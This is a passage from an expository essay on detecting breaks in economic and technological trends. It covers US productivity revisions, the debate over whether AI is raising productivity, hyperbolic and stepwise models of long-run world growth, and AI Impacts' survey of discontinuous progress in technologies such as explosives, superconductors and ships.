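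The formulas assume that a year's figure stays the same once published, but statistical agencies revise their figures for years as fuller records arrive and methods change. In January 1997 the official figure for US productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7 per cent. A year later it was 1.3, and by January 1999 it was 2.5. The data available in early 1997 showed slower productivity growth in 1995 and 1996 than over the previous 20 years, so the forecasters who lowered their estimates that year were responding sensibly to data that turned out to be wrong.

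To separate the effect of the revisions from the slowness of the rule, Edge and colleagues applied the same rule to the data available in February 2004. With the revised data, the rule gives a trend of 1.7 per cent for early 1997 instead of 1.0, and 1.8 for early 1999 instead of 1.4. Both sets of data give 1.9 for early 2000. Errors in the early data therefore kept the estimates too low for several years, and the corrections then made them rise abruptly. But forecasters using the rule would not have recognised the break quickly even with accurate data, because the estimate based on the revised data rises by only 0.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2000.

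Part of the rise in the forecasts in 2000 came from a change in how US statisticians measured output, not from faster progress. The new method, introduced in late 1999, added 0.4 points a year to measured growth in 1987–94, before the revival, and 0.2 points in 1995–98, during it. A forecaster who compared new figures for recent years with old figures for earlier ones would have mistaken some of this revision for an acceleration.

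Trend estimates are also weakest at the end of a series, even if nobody revises the data. Suppose a forecaster estimates trend growth in year 20 as the average of years 18 to 22. In year 20, only three of those five years are available. With independent yearly noise of 3 points, the standard error is 1.7 points instead of 1.3. The average of years 18 to 20 is also centred on year 19, so it lags behind any change. More sophisticated smoothing methods have the same difficulty, because they can use data from both sides in the middle of a series but only from one side at the end. The trend a chart shows for a past year may therefore differ considerably from what anyone could have calculated at the time.

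### Can other data shorten the wait?

Kahn and Rich tried to recognise breaks sooner by adding other series to the productivity data. In the growth theory they used, technical progress raises productivity, inflation-adjusted hourly pay and inflation-adjusted consumption per hour worked at the same long-run rate. Short-term disturbances affect the three differently, so a change that appears in all of them is more likely to be a change in the trend. A fourth series, hours worked, helps to identify the effects of the business cycle.

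Their model has two growth regimes, with trend growth of 2.9 per cent a year in one and 1.3 per cent in the other. For each quarter, it gives the probability that the economy was in the high-growth regime, without fixing in advance when the economy switched. With hindsight, it places the economy in that regime until 1973 and again from 1997.

Kahn and Rich tested what their model would have shown at the time by running it on the data available each August from 1993 on, except in 1996, when suitable data were missing. The probability of high growth rose clearly in the 1998 data, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the probability calculated with hindsight. The model would therefore have detected the change within two years of when it dates the change, and before economists agreed that growth had picked up.

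Recognising the break from productivity data alone would have taken much longer. Annualised quarterly growth has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. If the quarterly shocks are independent, the random-walk formula implies that a shift of 1.6 points would take 25 quarters, or just over six years, to detect. Kahn and Rich also found productivity data alone insufficient to establish the changes of regime, according to the abstract of *Tracking the new economy*, the more technical paper behind the model.

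The two-year result is still not a fully fair test. Kahn and Rich used only data available at the time, but they designed the model after the revival. They knew that growth had slowed and recovered, and a model with one slow and one fast regime suits that history. A forecaster in 1996 would have had to consider many other possibilities, including growth rates the country had never had.

### The slowdown of 2004–05

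The next break was a harder test of Kahn and Rich's model because it came after they had built it. From the third quarter of 2005, slow pay growth raised the model's probability of low productivity growth. The official pay figures were then revised upwards, and in November 2006 the probability was below 0.05. Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm and expected productivity growth of nearly 3 per cent to continue.

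Productivity grew by only 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so anyone who had extended 2.9 per cent for ten years would have overestimated its level by about 15 per cent. The economist John Fernald argues that productivity growth slowed before the recession of 2007–09, and economists who accept his argument usually date the change to about 2004 or 2005. If they are right, the model's apparent false alarm was correct and came at about the right time, but revised data then removed it. The forecasters in the survey had only just adjusted to the previous break. Their long-run estimate reached 2.6 per cent in early 2004, its highest since 1995.

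Productivity had weakened before the recession, so Fernald ruled out explanations based on disruption during or after it. He also used data on industries and states to rule out the possibility that the housing and finance bubble had distorted the figures. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively, which suggests that the gains behind the productivity revival of the 1990s had run out.

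DeLong (2014) disagreed with Fernald, concluding from Fernald's own calculations that the important break came with the recession. In Fernald's series for potential output, which estimates what the economy could produce without overheating, growth fell from 3.2 per cent a year between 2003 and 2007 to 1.45 per cent afterwards. But potential output also depends on the number of hours people can work, so it could have kept growing quickly for a while after productivity growth slowed. The two proposed dates are only three or four years apart, and so few observations can hardly show which is right when the yearly noise is as large as the change itself.

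Economists' long-run expectations changed as quickly as productivity did. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, infers from this that the trend changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both. Its model therefore allows people's beliefs about long-run growth to differ from the actual rate.

### Has US productivity turned upwards again?

On 5 November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter. Mutikani notes in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that growth over the whole year was 2.1 per cent. The Tribune gives the average since the end of 2019 as 2.2 per cent a year, 0.7 percentage points more than in 2007–19.

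That difference is too small to establish a break. With quarterly noise of 4 points, the average over 27 quarters has a standard error of 0.77 points, so the difference is less than one standard error. The noise may well be lower now than over the whole post-war period. If it has halved, the difference is 1.8 standard errors and would exceed two in early 2028 if growth stays at 2.2 per cent. With the full 4 points of noise, it would not exceed two until 2052. Both calculations treat the old rate of 1.5 per cent as exact, although it is an average over only 12 years.

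The recent figures look stronger if the comparison starts later. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, a note on the third quarter of 2025, Batten measures growth of 2.7 per cent a year since the beginning of 2023 and calls this well above trend. But growth began to pick up at that starting point, so the evidence has to meet the higher threshold that applies when the break date is chosen by searching the data.

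Revisions are again as large as the differences in dispute. In March 2026 BLS (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with new data for the fourth quarter, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. Quartz (2026) reported that BLS later cut its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent and raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent.

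### The case that the rise is cyclical

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argues that the rise comes from companies undoing their pandemic hiring decisions. Many had kept more staff than they needed because they feared they couldn't replace them. This labour hoarding lowered output per hour, which rose again as companies cut back, without any new technology. The rise would then be a gradual jump in the level of output per hour, not a change in the slope of its trend.

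A Chinese-language account of Luck's article, 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), reports that slower growth in labour input fully accounts for the rise in productivity growth from 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 since 2022. Capital investment also slowed, and the part of the rise left for technology is slightly negative. Luck also found that pandemic labour hoarding predicted productivity gains across industries, while none of six measures of exposure to AI was a statistically significant predictor.

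His remaining evidence concerns total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more hours and more capital do not explain. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines. It rose by only 0.07 per cent over the four quarters to early 2026, while labour productivity rose by 2.5 per cent. This is what Luck's explanation predicts, but it covers only the last year of the series. If the measure is about as noisy as labour productivity, one year's figure has a standard error of around 1.5 percentage points.

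Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, made a similar argument to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. He calculated that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it was falling in 2026 as labour productivity slowed. He spoke in July, before the stronger second- and third-quarter figures came out.

The pickup could also last even if AI didn't cause it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and attribute the pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. newmoney's *Οι Αμερικανοί εργαζόμενοι είναι πιο παραγωγικοί από ποτέ* lists digitisation, remote work and a shortage of workers among the possible causes. It also quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, who said in March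 2026 that he expected the high productivity growth to continue.

### The productivity J-curve

Weak early productivity figures need not count against AI, according to Erik Brynjolfsson, who has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will pick up in the 2020s. With Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, he argues that a technology with many uses delivers its benefits only after companies have reorganised around it by training staff, redesigning processes and developing new products. These investments take up working hours now, but national accounts mostly leave their results out of output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in the shape of a letter J.

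For example, suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, and their company assigns five of them to redesign its work around new software. Output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the five workers are creating something valuable. When they return to production, the company makes 110 units. Measured productivity is then 16 per cent above its low point but only 10 per cent above its starting level. A forecaster who relies on measured productivity would recognise the improvement late and then overestimate it.

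Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, sees signs of this pattern in companies today. He told 冯 that some have hired many people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now. Most have not adopted it on a large scale, but perhaps 10 per cent already benefit substantially. He estimates that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. That is about an eighth of the growth above the old rate, if that rate was 1.5 per cent a year. He expects growth to settle at around 2.5 per cent.

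Flat total factor productivity fits both the cyclical explanation and an early stage of the J-curve, so forecasters cannot tell from the figures for 2025 and 2026 which one applies. If Luck is right, growth will fall back once companies have shed their surplus staff, but if the J-curve holds, growth will rise as more companies finish reorganising. In the meantime, the J-curve is difficult to refute unless its supporters state beforehand when the upturn should come, because they can explain weak figures as investment and strong ones as the return on it.

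According to 虎嗅网, the US Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its main budget projection for the first time in February 2026. Each tenth of a percentage point in yearly productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. The office will have to publish several more projections before the data can show whether productivity growth has changed.

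## Was the Industrial Revolution a break or part of a longer acceleration?

The Industrial Revolution, the spread of machine production from late-18th-century Britain, came with a much larger change in growth than the US productivity shifts of 1973 and 1995. World population grew by about 0.07 per cent a year between the years 1 and 1600, and by 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Researchers agree that growth rose, but disagree about how it behaved in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. If growth had already been rising for thousands of years, the Industrial Revolution was the latest stretch of a smooth acceleration, but if growth had been slow and roughly steady, it was a break.

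### More people, more ideas

A larger population contains more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make no matter how many people use it. Technology should therefore improve faster when there are more people. For most of history, better technology also led to more people, because families with more food raised more children until food per person fell back to its old level. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combined these two effects into a feedback loop.

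In his simplest model, output is Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is below 1 because land is limited. Output per person is then Ap^(α−1). It stays at subsistence only if population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If 1 − α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate of land's share of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Technology itself grows at the rate gp, where g is each person's research productivity. Putting the two together gives

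growth rate of population = gp/(1 − α).

This is hyperbolic growth with b equal to 1.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. He regressed the population growth rate after each date on the population at that date. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the slope would be zero. The slope was 0.524 percentage points of yearly growth per billion people, with a standard error of 0.026, and the line passed almost exactly through the origin. The table compares that line with the growth rates in his data.

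| Year | Population (millions) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

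One line roughly fits growth rates both before and after industrialisation. It fits poorly in 1000 BCE, when the estimated growth rate was about six times higher than the line's value, but an error of 0.12 percentage points hardly affects a regression that also has to fit growth of 2 per cent.

Kremer also ran Chow tests for a break in 1800. With all the data, he could not reject the hypothesis that a single line fit the periods before and after. When he left out the data after 1960, he found a break, probably because the slower growth of recent decades no longer pulled down the later part of the line. The result for 1800 therefore depended on the last few observations. Kremer thought it plausible that research productivity had risen around the Industrial Revolution, which would be a break within his own model.

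He found separate support for the feedback loop in societies that had no contact with each other before 1500. Those that started with larger populations had faster technological change. This is evidence that population affects technology, but it does not rule out breaks in the trend.

### A curve with random shocks

A plague or a war affects growth long after it ends, because fewer people and less output also mean fewer inventions. Kremer's regression leaves this out by treating each period's error separately. Roodman built a model in which shocks feed into later growth:

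growth rate of output = sY^B + δ + random shock.

Here Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, δ is mostly depreciation, and B corresponds to b in the hyperbolic formula. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without shocks or depreciation, each doubling of output would then take about 68 per cent as long as the one before.

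Roodman simulated alternative histories with the fitted model. In one of the first 20, output took off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations. In this model, chance greatly affects when output takes off but hardly affects whether it does. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

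That close fit is to the same data he used to estimate the model. He also ran an out-of-sample test, refitting the model for each of 14 dates. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those fits included the fast growth leading up to them. If the model were right, three such results in a row among the 14 would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

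Roodman concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past. His model describes the long rise in growth rates well, but its predictions are too low for a century and then too high for decades. Random shocks around a smooth curve should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction.

### Growth in three modes

The main alternative describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted such a model to two million years of estimated world output. The table gives his preferred results from a 2000 revision.

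| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. The surprisingly late date for industry comes from the way Hanson combines an old mode's output x with a new mode's output y:

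Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, the two simply add up. A higher a makes the switch sharper, and a lower one makes it more gradual. Total output grows at a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a/(x^a + y^a) on the new mode. For that weight to rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes

ln 81/(a × the difference between the two growth rates).

Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, the formula gives a transition of about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry. The farming transition took about 1 per cent of the 224,000 years that output had previously taken to double. The industrial transition takes nearly half the time that output took to double under farming. It runs from about 1800 to the 2230s and is only half complete. So even in the best-known stepwise model, the Industrial Revolution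 is not a sudden break in world output.

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has more coefficients, and the errors in his fits followed swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring data points are not independent evidence. Replying to Garfinkel in a later debate about these models, Roodman objected that Hanson and most others in this field never specify how the errors should behave. Without that, no curve can rigorously be said to fit better than another.

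The output figures may exaggerate the change. Hanson used a series by DeLong (1998), who tried to account for improvements in the quality and variety of goods that standard statistics miss. Roodman explains that DeLong did this by adding an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. This raises annual growth by 0.7 percentage points after 1800 but leaves earlier growth unchanged, although goods had also improved in earlier centuries. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's data without the adjustment and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy, as expected if the Industrial Revolution was part of a longer acceleration.

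Under the stepwise reading, growth could still speed up sharply. Hanson calculated that if the next mode speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. According to Roodman, a later version, Hanson (2000), puts the doubling time in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson expects the change within about a century and a doubling time of a month or less. These forecasts rest on only two or three earlier transitions. When Hanson used the amount output grew under previous modes to estimate when the next would arrive, he got 1976 and 1996, both of which had already passed.

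### How good are the early figures?

Both models need growth rates from long before anyone kept economic statistics. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the sources and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thought a one-off transition fit the data at least as well.

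The case for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on one number, the population in the year 1. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year in the first period to 0.061 per cent in the second. If the population in the year 1 was 231 million, 36 per cent above Kremer's figure, growth was 0.041 per cent a year in both periods and there was no acceleration. Roodman weights his data using published error ranges, which put the margin for the year 1 at plus or minus 75 per cent. Historians' estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but many historians copied or adjusted each other's figures, so their agreement is little reassurance.

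Early estimates of world output add little to what population estimates already show, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year per person in 10,000 BCE. For years before 1500 without an income estimate, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. To test the effect of errors, he raised or lowered all the early figures together, adjusting older ones more. The date at which his model projects infinite output stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test could not show whether an error in a single year had created an apparent acceleration, because it moved neighbouring figures in the same direction.

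Garfinkel also estimated b from the population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, so the data do not show any acceleration before industrialisation. The range excludes Kremer's value of about 1 but comes close to Roodman's 0.55. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether b is 1, even though any value above zero eventually produces a singularity.

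Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the review with Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to provide much evidence. He thought that without them people would have to rely mostly on their prior beliefs, which should favour continuous acceleration. A model with three separate growth rates has more coefficients to adjust, and he said it fits very badly after 1500, when the data are best.

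Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce rising growth after 1500, and need not look like the sum of two exponentials. Much of the population growth in Europe and Asia during this period may also have come from an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. The later figures are also less reliable than they look. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15 per cent.

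He favored a transition mostly because farming and industrial societies work so differently. Farming economies relied on plants and animals for energy, had little formal research and taught few people to read. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a break less likely unless something caused them all to change together. If they changed at different times, growth would rise gradually.

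Archaeological evidence has not settled the question either. Researchers can use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough measure of population, and these estimates show bursts of growth in different regions at different times. Studies usually link each burst to the start of intensive farming. Christiano suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming by looking at when growth rose, which would be the same mistake as running a Chow test on a date picked from the chart. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question. Roodman liked this evidence best and said that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

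By the end of the exchange, Garfinkel considered the two readings about equally plausible. *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to the debate, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. Both sides could be partly right if regions broke their trends at different dates, because many local breaks can add up to a smooth world total.

### Output, output per head and productivity

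How abrupt the Industrial Revolution looks depends on the measure. When Roodman fitted his model to world population, the results were similar to those for total output, except that the median date at which the model reached infinity moved to 2175. The model did much worse for output per person. He estimated B at 1.7, and in the median simulation output per person became infinite by 6600 BCE. Output per person stayed close to subsistence for thousands of years and then rose within a few centuries, which is hard to reproduce with a smooth feedback loop. Total output looks smoother because population had been growing all along.

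Britain industrialised first and has unusually good records. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that its output grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3 per cent from 1801 to 1831, up from less than 1 per cent for most of the 18th century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later lowered the estimates for those two periods to about 1.4 and 1.9 per cent, which made the revolution look gradual. Because the population was also growing quickly, output per head rose by only about half a per cent a year even after 1801.

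Much of the revision came from giving less weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. If cotton grows by 8 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent, total growth is 2.4 per cent when cotton makes up 20 per cent of output and 1.35 per cent when it makes up 5 per cent. A historian of the cotton industry and a historian of national output can therefore disagree about whether there was a break even if they agree about what happened in every factory. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson made a related objection to Crafts and Harley in 1992, arguing that national totals hide how radically some regions and kinds of work changed.

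Crafts and Terence Mills returned to the question in 2017 in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, using yearly estimates going back to 1270. They found that output fluctuated around a trend made up of straight segments, as in Perron's account of US output, instead of following a random walk. Trend growth in output per person was zero until the 1660s, then rose twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. They also found that trend growth in industrial output rose substantially with the Industrial Revolution itself.

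Wages alone cannot show when productivity began to rise, because plagues also raised them. When the Black Death killed a large share of England's population, the survivors had more land each and earned more, even though farming methods had not improved. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson corrected for this effect in *When Did Growth Begin?*, using wages and population from 1250 to 1870. They found no productivity growth before 1600, slow growth for about two centuries, and faster growth from about 1810.

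The two versions of that study agree more closely on dates than on rates. In the 2021 working paper, productivity grew by 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810 and by 18 per cent a decade afterwards. The later published version gives 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent from 1810 to 1860. On these figures, annual productivity growth rose by only 0.3 percentage points around 1810, far less than output growth did. The published version attributes much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land in production, which made a growing population less of a burden.

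These British results fit neither simple story well. The first slope change came in the 17th century, long before the steam engine mattered, and the second came around or after 1800. Fitting straight lines to a smooth acceleration would also produce roughly this pattern of three segments, each steeper than the last.

Kremer's model predicts very slow progress before 1600, so the long flat stretch in the English estimates is not clear evidence of a break. The model implies that technology improved by about 0.07 per cent a year, or 0.7 per cent a decade, given the world population of 1500 and a land share of one third. The English estimates are evidence against the model only if they are precise enough to distinguish that rate from zero. The model also describes the whole world, and a single country can fall behind for centuries.

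### What slower growth since 1960 does to the hyperbolic model

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing 3.7 per cent a year. Roodman's curve requires much faster growth. Without shocks or depreciation, a hyperbola with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent, in 2019 and 8.7 per cent in 2026. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the full model gives even odds of growth reaching at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

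Each additional stretch of ordinary growth therefore makes the date when the fitted curve reaches infinity later. Roodman got a median date of 2031 using the series up to 2000, and 2047 after adding nineteen more years of data. A forecaster who keeps refitting the curve can always predict an explosion a few decades away without ever being clearly wrong, so the curve's failed forecasts matter more than its good fit to past data.

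Hanson's preferred model has a milder version of the same problem. It implies growth of a little over 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, rising towards 11 per cent as the industrial mode takes over. Actual growth over those years was about 4.4 per cent, even including the 0.7 points DeLong adds for better goods.

Kremer's theory can explain the slowdown. If population takes time to respond to better technology, incomes gradually rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. More output then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the feedback loop. His statistical evidence for a break in 1970 was weak, since he had only two observations after it. But he expected this slowdown to differ from earlier ones because it came from rising incomes rather than from wars and plagues.

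A broken loop also explains how growth in rich countries could stay steady for so long. If new ideas become harder to find, constant growth requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models of this kind are consistent with the lack of speed-up since 1880. The same models produce faster-than-exponential growth if extra output again leads to extra researchers. Roodman names AI as the most plausible way for that to happen.

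William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021. His tests depend on how easily computing and information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour and buildings. Suppose information becomes 20 per cent cheaper each year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices, is 1.25, spending on information rises by 75 per cent over ten years relative to other spending. The fast-improving part then gradually comes to dominate the economy, and total growth accelerates. If the elasticity is 0.75, relative spending on information falls by 43 per cent, and the slow-improving part holds growth back.

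Nordhaus checked whether the economy was moving toward a singularity by looking for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Some signs pointed that way, but most did not, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

His tests are better suited to detecting a gradual acceleration than to ruling out a future break. They use estimates of substitutability from past data, which could no longer hold if a technology could do work that only people could do before. A fast-growing sector can also barely show up in national figures for a long time. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years and adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth once it makes up a tenth of output. If it starts at a thousandth of output and doubles every 18 months, it takes about ten years to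 reach a tenth and adds only about 0.05 points to growth in the first year.

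## How often do single technologies jump ahead of their trends?

World output combines thousands of products and processes, so a sudden advance in one of them may not show up in the total. It is more likely to show up in a measure of a single technology, such as the power of explosives or the length of bridges. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends of this kind and counts how often progress jumped ahead of the trend.

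### How a leap becomes a number of years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, which they gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching for pictures of steep graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, they looked for measures that the technology might have affected and that had usable records. For example, a better cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, might change how much cotton a worker gins in a day, what ginning costs or how many workers get hurt. The choice of measure often depended on which data they could find. AI Impacts had not finished examining around fifty of the suggestions.

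For each data point, they then estimated the earlier rate of progress. They assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly showed something else, and leaned towards exponential in doubtful cases. They used the average rate between the first and last points of the period they judged relevant, not the slope of a fitted line. A point can count as a jump only if there are at least two earlier points.

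AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* applies this method to the energy an explosive releases per kilogram, with TNT set to 1. In its data, this measure rose from 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 to 1.85 for the best chemical explosive in 1942. The earlier growth rate was therefore

ln(1.85/0.5)/1,142 years = 0.115 per cent a year.

The plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. At the old rate, that advance would have taken

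ln(4,500/1.85)/0.00115 = about 6,800 years.

Only three years had passed, so the jump is still about 6,800 years. If the earlier trend was linear, the same bomb was 3.8 million years ahead of it. If the trend was exponential and the gunpowder figure is left out, the jump is more than 3,000 years. The jump is large under any reasonable choice of trend, but its size varies so much with that choice that the exact figure means little.

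AI Impacts calls a jump *moderate* if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate and *large* if it equals at least 100. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that the measure had clearly departed from an established trend. A large jump may not be robust, because a new point can easily land far from a trend line drawn through a few scattered points.

### The ten largest clear cases

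The group found 88 jumps of at least ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. They came from 63 events, since one event can affect several measures. Ten events caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BCE | Height of structures | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
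| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of any object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram | about 6,800 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
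| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five other events caused moderate robust jumps, including the Eiffel Tower in 1889 and the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, in 1956. The remaining 48 events also put some measure at least ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and often more than a hundred, but that trend was too unclear for the researchers to call the jump remarkable. They found no jump of even ten years in 18 trends, including the energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of transatlantic cables and the ratings of chess programs.

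### Did the faster rate last?

Explosives kept improving quickly after 1945. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1960 at 5 million times the power of TNT. Explosive power had doubled about every 18 months since 1945, compared with every 600 years before the bomb, so the trend both jumped and became steeper. But physics limited how long the new rate could last. Converting matter entirely into energy would release about 21 billion times as much as the same weight of TNT, and a forecaster in 1960 who extended the 1945–60 trend would have predicted explosives beyond that limit before 1980.

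Whether superconductors jumped ahead of their trend depends on the measure. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* found that the record for this temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin (K) a year from 1911 to 1986, when it stood at 35 K. Theory at the time seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1987 a ceramic from a newly discovered family reached 93 K. The record had risen 58 K in one year, which would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts puts the rate after 1986 at 5.7 K a year.

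At ordinary pressure, the burst ended in 1993 with a record of 133 K, which stood for over three decades. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 K by squeezing the material that held the old record, cooling it and suddenly releasing the pressure (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). The improvement is fragile, and one sample lost some of it after warming to room temperature. Even with the new record, the average gain since 1993 is only 0.55 K a year, close to the rate before 1986. If the record had kept rising by 5.7 K a year, it would now be about 320 K, well above room temperature.

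If records at any pressure count, the faster rate that began with the 1987 discovery lasted. Deng and colleagues cite a 2019 result of up to 260 K at nearly two million times atmospheric pressure, which makes the average gain since 1987 about 5 K a year. At pressures practical for power lines, the faster rate lasted six years, and then the old rate resumed.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship, the *Great Eastern*, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it 416 years ahead of the earlier trend for the Royal Navy's largest ships in tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity. The ship lost money, and nobody built a longer one until 1899. Nuño Sempere's independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, uses that 41-year gap as the size of the jump in length.

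On the old trend, a ship as large as the *Great Eastern* would have taken 416 years to appear, but shipbuilders surpassed it in 41 because ordinary ships began to grow much faster. The old trend was about 0.4 per cent a year, while a sixfold increase in about four decades requires more than 4 per cent a year. Nobody followed up the *Great Eastern*'s jump. It came near the time when growth sped up, but that change probably owed more to iron hulls in general.

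The Royal Navy's ships also show how a steady acceleration can look like a series of jumps. If the trend is linear at first and exponential later, as AI Impacts usually assumes, their tonnage jumped eleven times between 1701 and 1867, by 10 to 77 years each time. But the data also fit a hyperbola,

tonnage = 1/(c × year + d)^(1/3),

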